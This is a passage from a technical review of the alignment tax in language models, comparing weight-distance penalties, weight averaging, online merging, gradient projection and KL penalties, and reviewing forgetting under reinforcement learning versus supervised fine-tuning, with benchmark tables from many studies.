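| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
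| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points | 3.2 points |

This is the best pre-RLHF evidence for the distance view. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights removed most of the forgetting and also improved performance on the new task. The comparison with weight decay somewhat overstates the benefit, because weight decay pulls weights away from their pretrained values. Adding the importance term reduced forgetting by only about half a point more, far less than the digit experiments suggested. One likely reason is that the new tasks also used ordinary photographs, so the network could learn them without its weights moving far.

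*Mixout* (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019) limits how far weights move from their pretrained values without an explicit distance penalty. It modifies dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step by setting their outgoing weights to zero. Mixout instead resets those weights to their pretrained values for that step. The network therefore has to work with a random mixture of old and new weights, which discourages the new weights from straying. Lee and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this acts like a distance penalty that grows without limit as the share of replaced neurons approaches 100%.

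The mixout experiments fine-tuned BERT-large (340 million parameters) on four small datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Fine-tuning on so little data often failed, so each setup was run 20 times. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the average score rose from 38.8 with the usual settings to 57.9 with mixout at 80%. The best of the 20 runs barely changed, from 63.3 to 63.8. Mixout helped mainly by preventing failed runs. At 70%, one run on CoLA failed, compared with seven under the usual settings. A plain distance penalty, tested at four strengths, gave averages between 35.4 and 48.1.

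All these scores are for the new task. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting only in a small network that learned one set of handwritten digits and then another. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 99.2% to about 72% with mixout, and ended 4 to 11 points lower than that with dropout. Mixout reduced forgetting, but a loss of about 27 points is still large.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, start from the EWC formula, assume that every weight is equally important because they have no pretraining data, and arrive at the L2-SP penalty. Their training method, RecAdam, then fades the penalty out:

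RecAdam loss = s(t) × loss on new task + (1 − s(t)) × (γ/2) × (squared distance from the pretrained weights)

The new task's share, s(t), rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve. With one pair of settings they tried, it is under 1% at step 200, 50% at step 250 and over 99% at step 300. In their main runs, the model started from random weights rather than the pretrained ones, and the penalty pulled it towards the pretrained values during the first steps.

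RecAdam raised BERT-base's average on eight GLUE tasks from 83.2 to 84.3, slightly above the 84.1 of the much larger BERT-large. Chen and colleagues say they care only about the new task, and they never tested an old one. They measured forgetting as the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. A penalty on that distance reduces it automatically, so their results can't show whether distance is related to lost skills.

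*AdaptSum* (2021) applied RecAdam to BART, a model that generates text, during a second round of pretraining before summarization. The paper noted that RecAdam's success with BERT did not guarantee it would work in this setting, because both the training and the model's structure were different.

### The distance penalty under RLHF

Lin and colleagues were the first in this line of work to test a distance penalty on the alignment tax itself. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters and public pretraining data. They trained it to follow instructions, then to be helpful and harmless. For the second stage they mainly used rejection sampling, a simple form of RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate those answers.

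To measure the tax, they used four sets of common-sense and exam questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA), two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French to English. They tried these remedies:

- **Early stopping** ends training after two, four, six or eight rounds.
- **Weight penalties** include L2-SP and a variant that uses absolute instead of squared distances.
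- **LoRA** leaves the old weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them.
- **Distillation** penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities instead of its weights.
- **Weight averaging** takes a point on the straight line between the weights before and after RLHF.
- **Moving averages** repeat a similar kind of averaging during training.

They did not test EWC, mixout or RecAdam, so L2-SP is the only one of the older weight-based methods that their experiments judge directly.

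Every remedy reduced both the tax and the reward. To compare them, Lin and colleagues varied the strength of each one and plotted reward against benchmark scores. A method is better if it keeps higher benchmark scores at the same reward. By this standard, plain averaging beat nearly all the others, including the weight penalties. In separate tests, it also did much better than a stronger KL penalty. Rehearsal beat averaging on reading comprehension but fell behind on translation and common-sense questions, even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. The results were published as curves, so the size of the advantage can't be given as a single number.

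Averaging is also the cheapest to adjust:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF

A developer can try any α between 0 and 1 on a finished model, while changing the penalty strength requires a new training run. Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Taken literally, the formula would keep only a fifth of the change made by RLHF at that setting, which is hard to reconcile with no loss of reward. Anyone who copies the setting should first check whether a larger α favors the model from before or after RLHF.

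### Why averaging can beat a penalty

Part of the explanation is that a model halfway along the line can keep more than half of the gains with less than half of the losses. Suppose RLHF raises reward by 8 points and lowers the translation score by 8 points. If the damage grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights, as EWC assumes, the halfway model loses only 2 points on translation. If the reward levels off in the same way near the RLHF weights, the halfway model keeps 6 of the 8 points gained.

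But a distance penalty benefits from the same curves, so they explain why averaging works but not why it works better than the penalty. Lin and colleagues offer a theory based on features, the patterns a model uses to reach its answers. One model may recognize dogs by their shape and another by their fur. Each feature sometimes fails, but the two seldom fail together, so an average that can use both may do better than either model. The benefit is largest when the two tasks are similar and the models rely on different features. If the tasks have nothing in common, the features learned for the second don't help with the first.

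A penalty acts during training and makes every new feature harder to learn, so the penalized model may have fewer features to combine. Averaging lets the model learn them at full strength first. The theory covers a very simple classifier, but Lin and colleagues also tested one of its implications on the language model. The layers nearest the input handle basics such as word meaning, which almost any task needs, so averaging should help most there. When they averaged only the first eight of the 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose. The distance view could explain the better benchmark scores, but not why the reward rose when weights moved back towards their old values.

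They therefore chose a separate α for each third of the network and called the method heterogeneous model averaging. They applied it to two public chat models with about seven billion parameters. The second column of the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | Preferred by GPT-4 | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
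| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, but by at most about 1.5 points. The table omits the models' scores before preference training, so the share of the alignment tax that averaging removed can't be calculated from it.

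### Merging during training

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), of Alibaba's Qwen team, got a less favorable result in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. When they merged models from before and after preference training, benchmark scores recovered and on average exceeded those of the earlier model. But scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimate how much people would like the answers, dropped substantially. The team argues that a single merge can only trade off between two finished models, whereas merging at every training step can steer training towards a better model.

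Their online merging works like this:

1. Before preference training starts, compute how each weight changed during supervised fine-tuning. This is the difference between the supervised model and the base model.
2. At each step of preference training, compute the usual update to the weights.
3. Randomly set some entries of both the update and the stored difference to zero.
4. Add a weighted combination of the two to the current weights.

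Online merging keeps pushing the model in the direction that supervised fine-tuning took, while the reward pushes it elsewhere. Unlike a distance penalty, which would pull the model back to the supervised weights, the method doesn't try to keep the model close to its starting point.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and LLaMA models with up to eight billion parameters, using several methods related to DPO and about 61,000 pairs of answers. Across 12 benchmarks and the two preference tests, the version described here did better overall than the penalties and one-off merges they compared it with. Like Lin and colleagues, they used the supervised model as the baseline.

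### Removing harmful directions

Another approach lets the weights move any distance, but not in directions that affect general ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The method uses gradients. A gradient lists how fast a loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

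For a single general skill, the calculation is:

projected gradient = g − [ (g · r) / (r · r) ] × r

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss, r is the gradient of the loss on some general data, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (2, −4) and r = (1, 1). Then g · r is −2 and r · r is 2, so the formula subtracts −1 × (1, 1) from g and gives (3, −3).

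| | Ordinary step | Projected step |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weights, at a learning rate of 0.01 | (−0.02, +0.04) | (−0.03, +0.03) |
| Distance moved | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| Change in safety loss | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Change in general loss | +0.02 | 0 |

The projected step is almost as long as the original and keeps 90% of the safety gain without harming general ability. These figures hold only for small steps, because gradients change as the weights move. The formula also removes the shared part when g and r agree, which loses general improvements that safety training would otherwise have produced.

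Guanglong Sun and colleagues protected two directions, one computed from about 200 examples of helpful answers and the other from about 200 truthful ones. They recomputed both every few steps. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised safety training followed by DPO. StrongReject and WildChat test responses to harmful requests, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

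| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 |
| Safety training | 95.53 | 65.80 | 0.53 | 51.94 | 72.14 |
| With weight averaging | 73.44 | 50.00 | 1.62 | 60.44 | 72.93 |
| With LoRA | 100.00 | 69.85 | 0.00 | 29.39 | 64.79 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.16 | 35.20 | 3.49 | 56.93 | 70.86 |
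| With projection | 97.14 | 63.60 | 3.03 | 63.96 | 70.64 |

Projection kept nearly all of the safety gain and almost eliminated the loss on IFEval, while averaging lost much of the safety gain. On MMLU, however, projection scored lower than ordinary safety training. Projection was also less safe than ordinary training on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, with a WildChat score of 45.8 against 59.4.

The main result is an average gain of 42.74% over the original Qwen model with projection, compared with 33.98% without it. This figure averages percentage changes on ten tests, so a small absolute change has a large effect on the average where scores are low. About 7.5 of the extra 8.8 points come from SimpleQA alone, where the model went from answering 0.53% of questions correctly to 3.03%. The recovery on IFEval is more convincing than the average gain.

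In further tests on Qwen with DPO, the results depended heavily on the choice of examples. When the researchers protected only the helpfulness direction, the SimpleQA score recovered to only 1.94, compared with 3.35 when they protected both directions. When they never recomputed the directions, the score was 1.50, slightly worse than with no protection. Projection also adds training time, though less than rehearsal does. Supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in for rehearsal.

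### Did distance predict the tax?

The distance view was right about the basic trade-off. In the digit experiments of 2016, penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the old task but made the new one harder to learn. A careful reader in 2021 could have expected the same penalty in RLHF to reduce both forgetting and reward, as Lin and colleagues found.

Distance from the starting weights was a poor guide to which remedy would work best. Two weight changes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, and the most successful later methods control where the weights go, not just how far. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already made this point, but it was lost when later researchers turned to BERT. Without pretraining data, Chen and colleagues had to assume that all weights mattered equally. Scores on new tasks improved anyway, so little in the results of Lee and colleagues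 or Chen and colleagues could have revealed a problem with old tasks. Only Li and colleagues tested large pretrained networks on their old task, and those were image classifiers.

Pre-LLM research therefore partly anticipated the distance view. EWC might have done better than L2-SP under RLHF, and the projection results suggest that a few hundred well-chosen examples could stand in for the missing pretraining data. But those results also suggest that the importance of a direction changes during training, and EWC measures it only once, at the end of the old task.

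Researchers studying forgetting overlooked the idea of averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights, although it was available in time. Researchers trying to make models robust to unfamiliar data had proposed it in 2021, and Lin and colleagues took it from that work.

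## Reinforcement learning on text generators before RLHF

The distance penalties in the last section limit how far a model's weights move. Researchers who trained text generators on a reward instead limited how far the model's outputs move, and RLHF later used the same kind of limit. By 2021 they also knew that such training could make a generator stop writing normal language, or make it favor a few words or phrases over everything else it used to write.

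### A frozen copy of the pretrained model

In the mid-2010s, several groups pretrained a translation or dialogue model on human examples and then trained it further on a reward, such as its BLEU score. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) objected in *Sequence Tutor* that the second stage overwrote what the model had learned in the first. This loss matters most when the reward is incomplete, as it usually is. In music, for example, many rules of theory are easy to score, but nobody can write a formula for a beautiful melody.

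They worked with two generators, one for melodies and one for strings of characters that describe molecules. For each, they kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and trained another copy to maximize this objective:

objective = average reward / c − KL(new model ‖ frozen copy)

The constant c sets how much the reward counts. KL divergence measures how much two models' probability distributions differ. To estimate it, researchers generate sequences with the new model and calculate how many times more probable each one is under the new model than under the frozen copy. They average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models are identical.

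A simpler method adds the frozen copy's log probability to the reward. Suppose the copy writes melody A 60% of the time and melody B 40%, and both earn the same reward. Under the simpler method, a model scores higher by always writing A, because its average log probability is −0.51, compared with −0.67 for a 60–40 mix. Under the KL objective, the penalty is 0.51 for always writing A and zero for the mix. The KL term therefore also preserves variety, which was one of Jaques and colleagues' aims. People rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the pretrained network's, and a higher share of the molecules were valid.

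These tests were easier than RLHF in an important respect, because a melody generator only writes melodies and the KL term therefore covers everything it can do. In RLHF, the KL term covers only a small part of the model's abilities.

### Language drift

Researchers called the first problem language drift. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) describes a system that learned to identify objects in images through conversation. Training it with a reward made it succeed much more often, but its language drifted, and changing the reward only partly fixed this.

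Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift with a translation game. One model translated French into English, and a second, which had also learned from translated TED talks, translated that English into German. The researchers then trained the two models together on image captions. The first model's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German caption, so nothing required the message between them to stay in English.

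| Training | French to English (BLEU) | French to German via English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model trained, first kept fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With language-model and image terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When trained on the reward alone, the first model lost more than half of its English score, while the pair gained only about 2 points over the version in which the first model could not drift. The messages also tended to repeat the same word and grow very long, because nothing rewarded stopping, so the researchers had to cap their length.

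The language-model term rewards messages to which a separate model of English assigns high probability. It reduced the drift and improved the German. On its own, however, it rewards only fluency, so a fluent sentence about democracy could score well even if the caption is about elephants. The image term therefore rewards messages that match the picture.

The results also depended on the language model's training data. The figures in the table are for a model trained on Wikipedia. Without the image term, the English score was 25.05 with a language model trained on image captions and 23.60 with one trained on both captions and Wikipedia. The constraint worked best when the language model was trained on the same kind of text as the task.

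Yuchen Lu and colleagues (2020) tried another remedy in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They repeatedly trained a copy of the model on the reward and then trained the original to imitate the copy's messages.

This kind of drift damages the text being rewarded. InstructGPT instead did worse on benchmarks that its reward didn't cover, though people liked its answers to customers' prompts.

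### Peaked outputs

The second problem is that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few outputs. Choshen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, called this the "peakiness effect" and found it in both simulations and full-scale translation models.

This happens because the training algorithm samples outputs from the model and makes the rewarded ones more probable. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the third would make the best translation. In 20 samples, the first word comes up about 16 times and the third about once. If all three earn some reward, the first word gets most of the increases and can become even more probable, although the third is better. Choshen and colleagues concluded that finding better translations this way would take a very large number of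 samples.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested the suspicion that peaking explained the gains others had reported. The methods they tried generally made outputs more peaked, though less so when the model sampled more varied words during training. But BLEU did not rise in step with peaking, so reinforcement learning could improve translation in other ways while still narrowing the output.

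### The KL penalty in RLHF

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the KL penalty into learning from human preferences. They trained GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarize articles, using a reward model, which is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged. Without the penalty, GPT-2 could produce strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues, who followed this method for InstructGPT, also added the penalty to stop the language model from exploiting the reward model, not to preserve unrelated skills.

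The penalized reward is the first two terms of the PPO-ptx objective. It equals the reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model.

Suppose a 50-word answer has a reward of 1.5, and the trained model assigns each word 1.2 times the probability that the reference model does. The whole answer is then 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as probable, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.1. The penalty is β times this logarithm. At InstructGPT's default β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.18, which reduces the reward to 1.32. At a β of 2.0, the penalty is 18.2, which reduces the reward to −16.7.

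A standard result, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also use, gives the model that would maximize this reward on average:

ideal probability of an answer ∝ probability under reference model × exp(reward / β)

If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, a β of 0.02 multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(5), or about 148. A β of 2.0 raises the odds by only 5%. The default of 0.02 therefore leaves the model a lot of freedom, while 2.0 leaves it very little.

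### InstructGPT's KL sweep

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty could remedy the alignment tax in place of pretraining data. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term, using GPT-3 as the reference model and a range of values up to 2.0 for the penalty coefficient β. Even at the highest setting, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

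In a separate test that included the pretraining term, human raters gave poor marks to models trained with a β of 0 or 2. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. The poor result at 0 was to be expected from the drift studies, which had found that a generator trained on reward alone needs something to hold it to normal language.

The likely reason the sweep failed is that the penalty applies only to answers to the prompts used in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this argument precise by comparing two quantities:

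- **The usual penalty:** KL(new model ‖ old model), averaged over prompts from the new task.
- **The quantity that limits forgetting:** KL(old model ‖ new model), averaged over prompts from the old task.

For the second quantity, they prove that

change in average score on the old task ≤ B × √( H × D / 2 )

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old prompts. If scores run from 0 to 1, answers have up to 100 tokens and D is 0.0002, the average score can change by at most 0.1. If D is 0.02, the limit is 1 and guarantees nothing. The usual penalty offers this kind of protection only when the old and new prompts are similar, and InstructGPT's customers rarely asked for anything like a French translation test. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026)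 derives a related limit for supervised training, also from KL divergence on old prompts.

The older research partly anticipated the role of the KL penalty. It correctly showed that reward training overwrites a pretrained model and that using a frozen copy can preserve the model's language. But its experiments never separated the rewarded task from the other skills the model might lose, so they didn't show that the penalty would fail to protect those skills.

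### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

In 2025, two teams found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The earlier work on drift and peaking gave some reason to expect the opposite, as did a theoretical argument. Supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over all the examples it imitates, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on whatever scores well, so in theory reinforcement learning should abandon old behavior more quickly.

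Howard Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average loss in performance on the others, which included mathematics and safety tests. The training tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, which asks the model to reach a target number by arithmetic. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated correct answers from a larger Llama model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, which compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

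| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

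GRPO caused less forgetting mainly because the model learned from its own current answers, not because of the KL penalty. GRPO produced similar gains and losses with and without the penalty, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but most of it disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

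Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same conclusion with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a KL penalty on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They attributed the result to how far each method moves the model's outputs. Many tasks have several correct answers, and reinforcement learning favors those the model was already likely to give.

A small example uses pictures of handwritten digits, and the network only has to answer with an odd digit for an odd one and an even digit for an even one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, it gives 4 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 10% and 9 a probability of 40%. Both 4 and 8 count as correct. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the others in proportion, the probabilities become 83% for 4 and 17% for 8, a KL divergence of 0.51 from the original distribution. If supervised examples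 happen to label every even digit as 8, the network must move all its probability to 8, and the divergence is 2.3, although both trained networks score 100%.

In this setting, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much networks forgot an older task, recognizing items of clothing. Measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%, and one weighted by importance, as in EWC, was among the highest. This is further evidence against judging forgetting by distance between weights. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

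Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the digit network least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the answers it trains on, not from the algorithm.

### Do the findings conflict?

The 2025 studies and InstructGPT's sweep do not conflict on the main point. The 2025 studies compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, while the sweep tested whether a penalty could undo a loss in performance. Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause some. A measurement can also predict forgetting across many training runs even if penalizing it does little to prevent forgetting.

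The InstructGPT sweep, however, shows at most a partial benefit from KL penalties, although Shenfeld and colleagues cite InstructGPT as evidence that such penalties reduce forgetting. If divergence on the new task determines forgetting, as they propose, a β of 2.0 should have protected the model's benchmark scores by keeping it close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts. Their rule may hold for comparisons between ways of learning one narrow task, but fail when the new prompts are a poor guide to the old skills.

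Other results suggest the rule is incomplete. Across the models, methods and tasks that Howard Chen and colleagues checked, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. For example, a small Qwen model trained on MMLU lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0 when it learned from its own earlier answers, but only 11.9 points with a divergence of 9.2 when it learned from the larger model's answers.

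Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old skills than supervised fine-tuning did, despite a larger KL divergence on the old tasks. This is consistent with the limit proved by Luo and colleagues, which guarantees a small loss when the divergence is small but allows that a large divergence may do no harm. The study covers one three-billion-parameter model, and its reinforcement learning started from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the two methods did not share a starting point.

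Luo and colleagues challenged the 2025 results most directly. They suspected that earlier tests had used tasks the models already knew from pretraining, so they trained models on five recent datasets of image questions in sequence. The table shows average accuracy for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The loss is calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
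|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77% | 40.30% | 22.47 points |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.88 points |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.52 points |
| GSPO, a related method | 70.07% | 55.93% | 14.14 points |
| CPO, their own method | 69.73% | 67.32% | 2.41 points |

Reinforcement learning causes forgetting here, but less than supervised fine-tuning does. The same was true on 11 other benchmarks, where the average fell from 59.5 to 44.9 after supervised training and to between 50.9 and 53.1 after standard reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues argue that the KL penalty doesn't reliably help and report no consistent benefit across three model sizes, although it reduced forgetting by about 4 points on this model. Their method, a descendant of EWC, penalizes changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks.

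Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do worse than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on a larger Qwen model's solutions beat the reinforcement learning models on a hard science test outside its training. A Gemma model trained on the same solutions forgot much more broadly. The paper's explanation is that the solutions better suited a model from the same family.

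InstructGPT is another apparent exception. At the largest size, the model trained only by supervised fine-tuning scored 36.9 on French translation, and the PPO model scored 24.2. On QuAC, which asks conversational questions about a passage, they scored 45.2 and 34.5. At the smallest size, the PPO model scored higher on SQuADv2, with 45.4 compared with 36.9 after supervised fine-tuning. These comparisons are weak because the PPO models started from a different supervised model.

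The distance between old and new behavior may also matter. The 2025 experiments started from models already trained as assistants and rewarded answers that a program could check. For InstructGPT, OpenAI started from a text predictor and used a reward learned from human preferences. In a simulation by Howard Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did. That fits InstructGPT, but nobody has shown that it explains the model's loss in performance.

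The older theoretical expectation on this question was wrong in most of the settings researchers have since tested. The experiments on drift and peaking did not compare the two kinds of training, so they could not test it.

### Less variety, more confidence

The work on peaking better predicted another side effect of post-training, a loss of variety in models' answers. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF made answers much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, though the models performed better on unfamiliar prompts.

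At the usual settings, the KL penalty does little to keep a model from losing variety. Suppose a model stops giving answers that together had half the probability, and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Each remaining answer becomes twice as probable, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69. With a β of 0.02, the penalty is only 0.014, which a small difference in reward can outweigh. Jaques and colleagues designed the penalty partly to protect variety, but it can do so only if it is strong enough relative to the reward.

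Research on reasoning models describes similar effects. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) summarizes work in which reinforcement learning preserved general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning but reduced the range of things a model would try. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) examines models that forget how to solve problems they had mastered while still training on the same set. A benchmark average can hide this because newly solved problems offset the forgotten ones.

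InstructGPT's published results show an early sign of narrowing. To test for bias, Ouyang and colleagues had models choose between two nearly identical sentences, which might differ only in "he" or "she". They measured the models' uncertainty in bits, where 1 means an even split and 0 means complete certainty. These are the averages for the largest models with no added instruction.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
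|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

For a single pair, 0.735 bits corresponds to probabilities of about 79% and 21%, and 0.503 bits to about 89% and 11%. Both supervised fine-tuning and PPO made the model more certain, but the version with pretraining data was only as certain as GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect here, unlike in the study by Kirk and colleagues, but choosing between two sentences is a very different test from writing an answer.

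Reinforcement learning can destroy a model's calibration without any loss of knowledge. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% to one answer and 30% to another. If it picks answers at random in those proportions, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 70% of the time and earns more reward. Training therefore pushes its probability for that answer towards 100%, which makes the model more accurate but badly overconfident.

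Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found this kind of overconfidence after post-training and argued that it should count as part of the alignment tax, along with lost accuracy. The older research anticipated the loss of variety but only partly anticipated the loss of calibration, because Choshen and colleagues measured how peaked the outputs became, not whether the model's confidence still matched its accuracy. Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost calibration by averaging the weights from before and after alignment, and some of the averaged models were also more accurate than either original.

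## Intermediate-task training and instruction tuning

The supervised fine-tuning that caused so much forgetting in the 2025 comparisons trained models on one narrow task at a time. Instruction tuning is also supervised, but it mixes dozens of tasks. By the end of 2021, researchers had tried both approaches on BERT-like models and found that training on a single extra task could lower a model's scores on most others, while training on a mixture of about fifty usually raised them.

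### One extra task

BERT often failed on small datasets. RTE, the test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, has only about 2,500 training examples. MNLI asks nearly the same question about 393,000 pairs of sentences. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, used large datasets like MNLI to prepare models for small ones like RTE. The method, now usually called intermediate-task training, has three steps:

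1. Pretrain a model on unlabeled text.
2. Fine-tune it on an intermediate task that has plenty of labeled examples.
3. Attach a new classifier and fine-tune the whole model on the target task.

The researchers tried four intermediate tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In QQP, it judges whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In the fourth task, it detects sentences in which the researchers swapped some of the words. The table shows BERT-large's scores on GLUE's development data. For RTE and CoLA (the grammar test), each figure is the best of 20 runs.

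| Intermediate task | GLUE average | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| MNLI | 82.4 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
| SNLI | 81.4 | 80.1 | 57.0 |
| QQP | 80.9 | 74.7 | 56.8 |
| Swapped words | 77.4 | 59.6 | 52.4 |

Intermediate training on MNLI raised the RTE score by 13 points, but every intermediate task lowered the CoLA score. The swapped-words task lowered it the most, although spotting scrambled sentences seems like good practice for judging grammar.

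With intermediate-task training, BERT's average on GLUE's test data rose from 80.4 to 81.8, and its RTE score rose from 70.1 to 80.1. Phang and colleagues got these figures by choosing the best intermediate task for each target, or none if that worked better, as it did for CoLA. They could do this because each target had its own copy of the model. An assistant uses one model for all prompts, so its developers can't skip instruction tuning only for the prompts it makes worse.

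Intermediate training also made fine-tuning more reliable. Some runs on small datasets fail, scoring close to random guessing. With the target data limited to 5,000 examples, five of the 20 runs on a sentiment task failed without intermediate training, and only one failed after intermediate training on MNLI. Failures became rarer even on CoLA, where the best score fell.

### Eleven intermediate tasks compared

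In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) studied which intermediate tasks help and why. They trained RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, on one of 11 intermediate tasks, then fine-tuned separate copies on each of 10 target tasks and 25 probing tasks. A probing task tests one narrow skill, such as identifying the tense of a sentence's main verb. They also included a baseline that skipped the intermediate stage and ran everything three times, for a total of 1,260 results.

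The table shows score changes from the baseline, which averaged 78.2 on the target tasks. The last two columns are probes. In the first, the model has to detect whether a random word has replaced one of the words in a sentence. In the second, it has to detect whether two clauses joined by a word like "and" have changed places.

| Intermediate task | What the model learns to do | Average change on targets | Replaced-word probe | Swapped-clause probe |
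|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Answer questions about causes and effects in blog posts | +2.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
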